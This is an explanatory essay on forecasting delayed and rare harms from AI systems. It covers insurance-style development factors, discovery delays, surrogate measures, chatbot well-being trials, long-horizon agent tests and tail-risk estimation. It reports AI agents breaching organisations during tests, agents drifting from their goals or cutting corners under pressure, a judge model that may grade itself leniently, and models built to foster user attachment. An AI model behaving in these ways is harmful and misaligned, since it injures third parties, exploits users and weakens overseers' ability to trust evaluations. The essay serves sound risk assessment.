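Insurers' main tool is the development triangle, a table that groups losses by the year of their cause and the time since then. The invented example below gives losses, in millions of dollars, for four yearly versions of a coding assistant. Each row shows the losses caused by flaws in one version.

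| Version | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 6.2 | 11.0 | 14.8 | |
| Third | 8.4 | 15.0 | | |
| Fourth | 11.1 | | | |

The blank cells cover years that haven't happened yet, so the analyst estimates them from how harm grew in the older rows. The first three versions had caused $18.8M of harm after one year and $33.5M after two, so cumulative harm grew by a factor of 1.78 in the second year. The same calculation gives 1.34 for the third year and 1.20 for the fourth. Multiplying the fourth version's first-year harm of $11.1M by all three factors gives an estimate of about $31.8M after four years.

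Harm continues after year four, but the triangle has no data on it, so the analyst has to include a tail factor for all later growth. If delays are exponential with a mean of four years, the correct tail factor is 1.58. The product of all four numbers is the development factor, about 4.5. Multiplying the $11.1M of harm seen so far by this factor gives an estimated eventual total of $50M.

The tail factor is the weakest part of this calculation. One simple rule in *Estimating Tail Development Factors* (2006) uses the last observed ratio, here 1.20, as the tail factor. Another assumes that the part of the ratio above 1 shrinks by a constant proportion each year. If it halves every year, the tail factor is about 1.21. With either rule the estimated total is about $38M, which is $12M too low. These rules work best once growth has almost stopped, and growth in a slow process like channel B has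 not almost stopped after four years.

Development factors cause another problem for a new system. Multiplying the first year's harm by 4.5 also multiplies the effect of chance, so a single unlucky break-in can add tens of millions to the estimate. If nothing has gone wrong yet, the estimate is zero whatever the factor.

The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method reduces this problem by adding a prior estimate, one that the analyst makes without using the new losses. Alai, Merz and Wüthrich name it and the triangle method, which actuaries call the chain ladder, as the two most common reserving methods. The analyst keeps the harm seen so far and uses the prior only for the part still to come. With a development factor *f*, the share that should have appeared already is 1/*f*, so

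$$\text{estimated total} = \text{harm seen} + \text{prior estimate} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{f}\right)$$

Suppose that before the year began, the assessors estimated the eventual harm from flaws at $40M, perhaps by multiplying the expected number of serious flaws by the chance that attackers use one and the cost of a break-in. With a factor of 4.5, about 78% of that harm, or $31.2M, should arrive after the first year.

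| Harm seen in year one | Development factor alone | Bornhuetter-Ferguson, $40M prior |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $31.2M |
| $11.1M | $50M | $42.2M |
| $22.1M | $100M | $53.3M |

The estimates in the last column are much steadier. IRMI's *Bornhuetter-Ferguson technique* recommends the method when losses are infrequent but potentially very severe, because early losses are then a poor guide. Many of the harms people worry about from AI fit this description.

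The steadiness comes mostly from the prior. The formula is a weighted average of the other two estimates, with a weight of 1/*f* on the development-factor estimate. That weight is 22% after one year and 63% after four, so a developer who starts with a very low prior will see little correction from the first year of data. The method also leaves the expected future harm at $31.2M after a year with no break-ins, although such a year should reassure the assessors somewhat. I still prefer $31.2M to zero, and some other readers would too.

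### What one year of data reveals about channel B

The factor of 4.5 depends on the worked example's assumed mean delay of four years. A real assessor would know the $11.1M figure but not the mean delay. Here is what the same first year implies under three assumptions, all with exponential delays.

| Mean delay | Share of harm in year one | Development factor | Estimated total | Harm by year 2 | Harm by year 4 |
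|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39.3% | 2.5 | $28.1M | $17.8M | $24.3M |
| 4 years | 22.1% | 4.5 | $50M | $19.7M | $31.6M |
| 8 years | 11.8% | 8.5 | $94.1M | $20.8M | $37.0M |

The totals differ by a factor of more than three, yet all three rows match the first year exactly. The reason is that when delays are long compared with the time observed, harm arrives at a nearly steady rate. If *H* is the total harm and *m* the mean delay, then

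$$H\left(1 - e^{-t/m}\right) \approx \frac{H}{m}\,t$$

for small *t*. Early data therefore tell the assessor roughly what *H/m* is. In the table, the total divided by the mean delay is $14.1M, $12.5M and $11.8M a year. A large amount of slow harm and a smaller amount of faster harm look almost the same at first.

In principle, the assessor could separate them by checking how quickly the rate falls during the year. The first six months should contain 56% of the first year's break-ins if the mean is two years, and 52% if it is eight. If the $11.1M came from 22 break-ins of about $500,000 each, that is a difference of one break-in, and chance would easily produce a larger difference. The assessor would need about 460 break-ins for the gap between the two-year and eight-year percentages to reach two standard errors, and about 4,000 for the gap between the four-year and eight-year percentages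 to do so.

Outside evidence, such as the history of older flaws, is more useful. TU Darmstadt's figures for how long vulnerabilities last, two years in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL, can serve as a rough substitute for the mean delay. The total is $28M with Chromium's figure and $83M with OpenSSL's, so the assessor would want to know which project the companies' code resembles more.

Evidence about the total works as well. If security auditors searched a sample of the code and their findings implied about $50M of eventual harm, then $11.1M would be 22% of it and the mean delay would have to be about four years. An audit also produces a list of known flaws. The team can follow those that nobody has repaired and count the ones that remain unused, as in the example with 100 flaws. (It would be hard to justify leaving serious flaws unrepaired for the sake of the study, so in practice the team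 would treat each repair as the end of observation.)

Waiting also helps distinguish the three rows, but slowly. They differ by only $3M after two years and by almost $13M by year four, long after the companies have had to make their release decision.

### When the hazard changes with age

An exponential delay has a constant hazard, but the actual hazard may change with age. It may fall because attackers exploit the easy flaws early and the remaining ones are safer, or rise because attackers' tools improve. The Weibull distribution covers these possibilities with a shape parameter *k*. The hazard falls with age if *k* is below 1, stays constant if it is 1 and rises if it is above 1. All three rows below have a mean delay of four years and $11.1M of harm in the first year.

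| Hazard | Yearly rate at year 1 | Yearly rate at year 4 | Share of harm in year one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (*k* = 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.18 | 50.7% | $21.8M |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 22.1% | $50M |
| Rising (*k* = 2) | 0.10 | 0.39 | 4.8% | $231M |

Even a correct mean delay is not enough to estimate later harm. If the hazard rises over time, very little of the harm occurs in the first year, so a first year with little harm is almost no evidence that later years will be similar.

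The average hazard can also fall while each flaw's hazard stays constant. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to exploit, with a mean delay of one year, and half are hard, with a mean of seven. The overall mean is still four years. But attackers exploit the easy flaws first, so the average hazard among the remaining flaws drops from 0.57 a year at the start to 0.40 after one year and 0.15 after five. An assessor might wrongly conclude that individual flaws become safer with age.

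Researchers have debated the same ambiguity in AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard per minute of human working time fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. On that model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord noted in a footnote that mixing easier and harder tasks could make a constant hazard appear to fall. In 2026, after further analyses, Ord concluded that the hazard probably does fall as a task goes on.

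Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that success rates at different task lengths can't support that conclusion, but that repeated runs of each task can help. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs succeed 50% of the time. The single-run score is 50% in both cases, so repeated runs are needed to measure how much the tasks differ.

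Zhao applied this idea to two releases of METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five leading models in the older release, comparisons between separate batches of runs suggested that the average hazard was not constant or falling. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five models where that comparison was possible. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people, none of ten leading models gave that result. The work is therefore better evidence that the question is open than that hazards rise. It is also a single-author preprint, and it assumes that a long task behaves like a shorter one that continues, which METR's data can't test.

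For channel B, the closest equivalent to a repeated run would be the same flaw in several companies' programs. If attackers tend to exploit either all copies of a flaw early or none of them, the flaws probably differ a lot in how hard they are to exploit. But the copies are not independent, because an attacker who learns to exploit one can quickly try the others.

### Harm that has happened but that nobody has noticed

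The calculations so far treat harm as visible on the day it occurs. Several incidents in 2026 were discovered long after they occurred, even when the developer held the records.

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, US time. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Agency staff saw the email on 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to notify the agency.

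Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A Google model breached three companies during a test in May, according to the Ukrainian news site bzh.life (*ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*).

The average of these delays underestimates the usual time to discovery, because the list includes only breaches that somebody has already found. A breach from June that takes a year to find is missing from a list made that September. The bias is worse for recent breaches, since only those found quickly can be on the list yet.

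To see the size of the effect, suppose breaches occur at a steady rate for ten months, discovery delays are exponentially distributed, and an assessor then averages the delays of the breaches found by then.

| True mean delay | Share of breaches found | Average delay among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 1.9 months |
| 12 months | 32% | 2.9 months |

The true delay is four times as long in the second row, but the observed average is only one month longer. In that row, two-thirds of the breaches are still unknown. This differs from right-censoring because the assessor doesn't even know that the missing cases exist, and so can't add their time at risk to the total. (Statisticians call it right truncation.)

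The Medicare case might easily have been missing from the list. OpenAI found the breach through a review that began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The review covers tests back to November 2025 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)), so older breaches with longer delays may still be found.

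Discovery delays also depend on how hard people look for breaches. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time and had alerted the New South Wales government to a later breach within 48 hours. A development factor based on the months before this monitoring began would be too high for the months after it. When a company searches its old records, assessors can also mistake a burst of discoveries for a burst of new breaches unless they record the dates of occurrence, discovery and notification separately.

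Discovery delay can make the estimate for channel B much too low. Suppose companies take six months on average to notice a break-in, again with exponential delays. Of the $11.1M of harm that occurs by the end of the first year, the assessors would know about only $6.5M. If they multiplied that by 4.5, they would estimate a total of $29M instead of $50M. The factor has to cover the whole delay from when the flaw is written to when the harm is discovered.

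### Models that assume nothing changes

When we apply a development factor from older versions of the assistant, we assume that new flaws will behave like old ones. Suppose that after the first year, the companies buy a scanner that finds and repairs half of the remaining dangerous flaws. The harm still to come falls from $38.9M to $19.5M, and the total from $50M to $30.5M. If attackers instead get a better tool and the hazard doubles, harm by the end of year two rises from $19.7M to $26.4M, but the total stays at $50M because attackers in this example eventually use every flaw that counts towards it. If the tool also makes previously safe flaws worth attacking, the total rises as well.

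Scenario models often have the same limitation. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of one likely attack path against a defender whose behaviour the modellers fix in advance. But defenders and attackers respond to each other during an attack, which may last weeks, and both change their methods from month to month. Jackson and colleagues therefore doubt that one representative attack chain can cover a year of risk, let alone several. This seems right for cyberattacks, where the AI model an attacker uses in December may not have existed in January.

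The alternative is a time-indexed model, in which probabilities can change from one period to the next. Modellers can also add rules for how defenders respond to attacks. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible but warn that it greatly increases the number of quantities to estimate and the uncertainty about them. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated. If each parameter has its own value in every month of a year, there are 60 parameters and 1,770 pairs. Nobody has the data to estimate all those correlations, and if a modeller assumes instead that the parameters are independent, the more complicated model may still be wrong.

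Another option is to keep the model static and replace it often. Participants in the workshop behind the paper did not agree on how often, but they generally preferred updating when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign or the failure of a central assumption could each prompt an update. They also worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

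As a compromise, the assessors could let channel B's hazard change only at a few named events. They might use 0.25 a year until attackers can search old code with far fewer resources, and a higher rate afterwards. That adds two uncertain quantities, the date of the change and the new rate, while a separate hazard for every month would add many more.

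## Using early measurements to predict later effects

Development factors don't help with a new assistant that has not caused any harm yet, or with a harm such as the loss of reviewing skill, which never produces a dated event to count. An assessor can instead use what statisticians call a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. For channel B, the security flaws, an obvious candidate is the number of serious flaws that an audit finds after one month. Counting these flaws takes weeks, rather than the years it would take to wait for the break-ins.

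A surrogate must meet two conditions besides correlating with the late outcome. First, the AI system must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. For example, if the number of flaws in a program is the surrogate for later losses, two programs with the same number of flaws should have the same expected losses whether or not an AI assistant helped write them. Second, the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome must be the same in the new setting as in the data the assessor used to learn it.

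### Building a surrogate index

One early measure rarely captures everything that matters later, so economists combine several into a surrogate index, which is the late outcome predicted from those measures together. The index is useful because the treatment and the late outcome do not have to be in the same dataset. Old records supply the early measures and the late outcome, while a short experiment supplies the treatment and the early measures.

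Here is how it might work for the coding assistant, with invented numbers.

1. The assessors collect records of older programs, from first release to retirement. For each program they know the number of serious flaws after one month, the percentage of code that nobody reviewed, and the total cost of later break-ins.
2. They fit a formula to these records. Expected cost turns out to be $20,000 per flaw plus $1,000 per percentage point of unreviewed code.
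3. They randomly assign new programs to teams with or without the assistant and take the same two measurements after a month. Programs written with it average five flaws and 30% unreviewed code, and the others average three flaws and 20%.
4. They put these averages into the formula, which predicts a cost of $130,000 per program with the assistant and $80,000 without it.
5. The difference of $50,000 is the estimated effect on each program. For 1,000 programs it comes to $50M, the same as channel B.

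In symbols, let *S* be the early measures, *Y* the late outcome and *h(s)* the average of *Y* in the old records when *S* = *s*. Then

$$\text{estimated effect} = E[h(S) \mid \text{assistant}] - E[h(S) \mid \text{no assistant}]$$

Now suppose the assistant also leaves programmers less familiar with their own code. When attackers break in, the team takes longer to find the hole, and every break-in costs 50% more. The audit after one month finds the same flaws as before, so the index still gives an effect of $50,000 per program. But the true cost with the assistant is $195,000 per program, and the true effect is $115,000. Across 1,000 programs, the index misses $65M of harm from this second causal path, and a larger experiment would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

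The index can also be wrong when there is no second path. If attackers have better tools now than when the older programs were in use, and both amounts in the formula have doubled, the true effect is $100,000 per program.

The one-month experiment can't reveal either error, because it contains no late outcomes. Records from an earlier version of the assistant might help. If programs written with that version later cost more than other programs with the same early measurements, either the assistant does harm that the early measurements miss or the teams that chose it were already different. No difference in cost would be somewhat reassuring about the new version, though the new version may have side effects that the old one lacked.

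### Trials of chatbot use

Chatbots are a harder case than code because they may affect people slowly and in several ways at once. Two randomised trials each lasted four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, which tested models designed to befriend their users. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, but it reports a survey rather than a trial. The researchers questioned users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, and again about a year later.

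| | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Llama-3.1-70B, altered to be warmer or colder | Character.AI |
| Participants | 981 | 2,028 UK adults, plus 1,506 who had a single conversation | 1,182 |
| Use | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for 4 weeks | Whatever people chose |
| Assigned at random | Text or one of two voices; type of topic | Warmth of the model; topic; whether it remembered earlier chats | Nothing |
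| Stayed to the end | 981 counts only the final sample | 89% (87% of the single-conversation group) | 37% |

Kirk and colleagues varied a model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. First impressions were therefore a poor surrogate for later appeal, and a developer who chose a model based on single conversations would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the warmer one.

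First impressions would have predicted attachment even less well. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month while the models' appeal declined. Their desire for future AI companionship was also 5.8 points higher. Among people who had only one conversation, the corresponding difference a month later was 1.3 points, which chance could explain. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person comes to want it more while liking it less.

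None of this had a visible effect on mental health within the month. The difference between the warmer and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough that a large average effect over four weeks of light use looks unlikely, though a few people could still have been seriously harmed. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics lowered emotional health slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations.

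Fang and colleagues also found small differences. After they adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, the neutral voice had a coefficient of −0.04 for loneliness compared with text, on a scale from 1 to 4. For emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, the coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the more engaging voice. Voice therefore looks slightly better than text, but people assigned to a voice also used the chatbot for longer, about 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and longer use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. The adjusted estimates leave out any harm that a voice does by keeping people talking.

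The link with longer use may not be causal, because participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the small fall in average loneliness over the month came from chatbot use or from the holidays or the season. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers first measured emotional dependence at the end of week one, so the starting level includes any dependence that developed in the first few days.

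### From a month to a year

Extending the monthly trends gives implausible results. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week. At that rate it would rise by about 100 points in a year, the full length of the scale. Most of the increase also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so it may reflect the end of the study more than the passage of time.

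Attachment after four weeks might still predict harm after a year. To use it as a surrogate, assessors would need records of people's attachment after four weeks and their well-being a year later, which neither trial provides.

Zhang and colleagues followed people for about a year, but 743 of the original 1,182 did not complete the second survey. The results would make the service look better than it is if people who were doing badly were less likely to reply, or worse than it is if contented users lost interest in the survey.

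Among the 439 who replied, those who used Character.AI most intensively at the start tended to remain the heaviest users a year later. The standardised coefficient was 0.43, meaning that people whose use was one standard deviation higher at the start had use 0.43 standard deviations higher at follow-up, on average. Heavier use at follow-up was associated with less time spent with other people in person (−0.17), which was associated with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact with people mainly explains the association between chatbot use and well-being.

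Their estimates support this less strongly than the wording suggests. For intensity of use, the path through in-person contact has a coefficient of −0.02, while the association that remains after accounting for contact is −0.06. The remaining association is not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show that it is zero. In-person contact would therefore be a doubtful surrogate, because an assessor who tracked only contact might miss most of the association. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the later measures of chatbot use, contact and well-being all come from the same survey. Someone who became depressed might have stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot as a result.

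There is no randomised evidence here about a full year of use. A one-year trial would be valuable, but it would need to retain its participants. If 11% left every four weeks, as in Kirk and colleagues' main trial, only about 22% would remain after a year.

### What is measured and what is argued

Several position papers from 2026 call for tests that follow users over time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that single-session tests miss harms that build up through many small nudges, and that developers should offer a mode trained for long-term well-being. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, similarly argue against training models on immediate satisfaction. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes how language researchers could collect data across many sessions, using measures from the behavioural sciences.

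Anderson and colleagues' central criticism of single-session tests has good experimental support. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models became less appealing over time, and that an effect on future demand appeared only with repeated use. There is much less evidence that such changes add up to serious harm. Anderson and colleagues rely partly on press accounts of users who lost touch with reality after days or weeks of intense conversation. These alarming accounts are a good reason to look for more cases, but they don't show how common such breakdowns are or how many would have happened anyway. The proposed well-being mode would need a trial to show that it works.

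Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. This measured effect makes the coding assistant's effect on reviewing skill more plausible, although reviewing code differs from treating cancer. Their claims about whole societies, such as the weakening of collective memory, rest mostly on reasoning about what might happen if many people changed their habits. An assessor could list these societal harms but would have no basis for quantifying them.

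### Longer tests of agents

A longer test of an agent can mean more turns instead of more weeks. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave agents workplace tasks in simulated software while an attacker model pressed them to cut corners. A turn is one message from the attacker and one response from the agent. In a supplementary test, they ran 180 scenarios on five models with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten. The scenarios cover 16 types of failure, but Jia and colleagues report only two separately: long-horizon instability, in which errors build up over many steps, and objective drift, in which the agent gradually abandons its original goal.

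| Type of failure | Scenarios | Unsafe, 4 turns | Unsafe, 10 turns | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 28 (80.0%) | 0.031 |
| Objective drift | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 22 (62.9%) | 1.000 |
| The other 14 types combined | 110 | 34 (30.9%) | 39 (35.5%) | Not given |
| All | 180 | 78 (43.3%) | 89 (49.4%) | 0.035 |

We can use the p-values to infer how many scenarios changed in each direction. For long-horizon instability, the exact test gives 0.031 if six scenarios changed from safe to unsafe and none changed back. For the whole set, 0.035 implies that 17 scenarios became unsafe and six became safe. Extra turns can't undo an unsafe action, so those six presumably reflect chance differences between runs or between verdicts. Among the other 145 scenarios, the number judged unsafe rises only from 56 to 61, which chance could easily produce. The test is therefore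 decent evidence that short runs understate long-horizon instability, but weak evidence about other types of failure.

GPT-5.4 played the attacker, judged the runs and was one of the five models tested. If it judges its own conduct leniently, its measured unsafe rate will be too low. The comparison between four and ten turns is less affected, because the same judge marked both, but a judge that flags long transcripts more readily would raise the ten-turn rate even if the models behaved no worse. Jia and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's verdicts against people's on 160 runs from the main study. Individual human verdicts matched the model's 78.1% of the time, and pairs of people agreed on 80.0% of runs. All of those runs had a four-turn limit, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 judges longer runs differently.

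### Simulated time

A simulation can cover a much longer period. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run an invented software company for 500 simulated days. Each agent starts with $1M and no customers, then sets prices, buys advertising and pays for research. Some results arrive late, because research takes days to weeks and customers may cancel long after the mistake that annoyed them. Only three models finished with more than $1M, and none did as well as a simple rule-based program. Claude Opus 4.8 at first gained more customers than Claude Fable 5, then lost all of them partway through. A test that compared customer numbers early on would have wrongly ranked Opus 4.8 higher.

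Simulated time is therefore useful for finding out what an agent does over hundreds of connected decisions, but much less useful for finding out what happens to everyone else. If the assessors built a simulated company to study channel B, they would have to write a rule for how long attackers take to use a flaw. If they chose an average of four years, the simulation would return about four years, and running it a thousand times would only estimate that assumption more precisely. The simulation would also never produce a kind of attack that they had not programmed.

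Having language models play the customers or citizens does not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues mostly used explicit rules instead because, in an earlier benchmark, a supplier played by a language model could reward an agent's unrealistic promises. In a simulated society, a chatbot user's loneliness after a simulated year is text that a model has written. Assessors would still have to compare it with the loneliness of real people after a real year, and by then they would already have the data they wanted.

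### How longer tests fall behind

Longer tests also cost more, and developers keep releasing new AI systems. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, modelled this problem with METR's data. In the model, the task length that an AI system completes half the time doubles about every seven months, the trend in METR's 2025 paper, and a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full evaluation has to cover the range from tasks the system solves 90% of the time to tasks it solves 10% of the time. As systems improve, that range moves towards longer tasks, so the cost of a full evaluation also doubles about every seven months, increasing about 380 times over five years.

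When money is short, Bova's testers first drop the longest tasks, which account for most of the cost. By Bova's formula, half the budget still covers tasks up to about half the maximum length.

Bova then simulated how soon testers would notice that a system had reached a horizon of 2<sup>20</sup> seconds, about 12 days of continuous human work. One scoring method adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. Without the hardest tasks, a system can't score high enough to cross the threshold, so testers notice late or never. METR's method instead fits a curve of success rate against task length and estimates the horizon from it. In the simulations, testers using this method noticed the crossing on time even after large budget cuts.

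That result follows partly from the assumptions of Bova's simulation. The simulated systems' success rates follow the same kind of curve that METR's method fits, so performance on short tasks is a reliable surrogate for performance on long ones. This link would fail for a real system that became unstable on long tasks. Bova also defines the lag as the median delay among simulations in which testers notice the crossing. Simulations in which they never notice it become more common as the budget shrinks but do not lengthen that median, so a reader also needs the detection rate.

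Bova's costs cover only running tasks, and the paper leaves research time and staff budgets for later work. Tests of human consequences are probably limited more by calendar time than by cost. If horizons double every seven months, the newest systems at the end of a one-year trial would have horizons about 3.3 times as long as those of the newest systems at its start. The trial would still show something about how people respond to chatbots, but assessors would have to argue that the finding applies to the new model, as they would for a surrogate based on old records.

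### Choosing between a longer test, a surrogate and monitoring

The choice depends mostly on which step in the chain from use to harm is slow.

1. Write down the steps and mark the slowest. If the system's own behaviour changes over many turns, run it for longer or in a simulation. This usually takes hours or days.
2. If the slow step happens in people or in the outside world, compare its length with the time left before the decision. Run a trial if much of the effect should appear by then and enough participants are likely to stay.
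3. If the effect would arrive too late, look for a surrogate with old records that contain both the early measure and the late outcome. List the other ways in which the system could affect that outcome and measure as many as possible. If some remain and all of them would add harm, treat the estimate as a minimum.
4. Plan to monitor after release in every case, but rely on monitoring alone only if people can notice the harm early and reverse it. Before release, fix the measurements, the level of harm that would stop the rollout, and who has the authority to stop it. Giving the system to half the companies a year later provides a comparison group.
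5. If the harm is irreversible and there is no credible surrogate, monitoring would mostly count the victims. The decision then needs a defensible upper bound on the harm, and a smaller release if nobody can supply one.

For the coding assistant, this leads to different choices for different harms.

| Harm | Slow step | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws (channel B) | Attackers take about four years to use a flaw | Use an audit as a surrogate, then monitor break-ins |
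| Loss of reviewing skill | Skill fades over months or years | Run a trial in which programmers regularly review code without the assistant |
| Errors that build up during long tasks | The assistant's own behaviour over many turns | Run longer tests |
| One large incident (channel C) | None | Run more tests, since longer ones add little |

The incident in channel C has only a 1% chance of happening, so the assessors would most likely not see it even if they watched the companies for the whole year.

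## Estimating rare and very large losses from small samples

A year without the incident provides little evidence about channel C, so the assessors need other ways to estimate how often the incident happens and how much it costs. More testing improves the frequency estimate but helps much less with the cost estimate, since no test run shows what a lawsuit or a week without hospital records would cost.

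### What a test with no failures rules out

Suppose testers run the assistant 1,000 times and it never does anything destructive. If runs are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

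$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and 3/*n* approximates it because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound is 0.3%, and ten million uses at that rate would produce 30,000 failures.

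The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But the testers would need 30 million runs without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in ten million uses. The bound is also too low when runs repeat the same tasks, as METR's do. If the task completely determined whether an agent failed, METR's six attempts at each of about 170 tasks would count as only 170 runs, and the bound would be 1.8% instead of 0.3%.

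The bound is much weaker for channel C. Watching one group of companies for one year gives *n* = 1, and if no incident occurs, the exact formula rules out only yearly probabilities above 95%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 years without an incident, or six such years with 50 groups if their incidents were independent.

### Forecasting the worst query

Testers can learn more from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that any one answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 will almost always look safe if it is tried only once.

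Their method has five steps.

1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. For each, record the fraction of queries that score at least as high, which is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score in a sample of 1,000.
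4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

If the line is log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the fraction, the forecast score is

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many draws approximately follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, for which this relationship is nearly linear in the tail.

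In an invented example, 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>), and 1 in 1,000 has at least one in ten thousand (10<sup>−4</sup>). Taking ten times as many queries shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third of its current value.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
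|---|---|
| 1,000 | Fails 1 time in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | Fails 1 time in 460 |
| 100,000 | Fails 1 time in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | Fails 1 time in 15 |

The same line also gives the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers every query once.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

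Over a wider set of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, which is too far off to be useful. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a standard bell-shaped curve fitted to all the scores. This suggests that ordinary queries don't predict the worst ones well.

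### Improving the forecast, and where it fails

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence because estimating the chance of *any* harmful answer takes a great many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced that cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model, using steering vectors like those in Kirk and colleagues' chatbot trial, and collect its answers. Each answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

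$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

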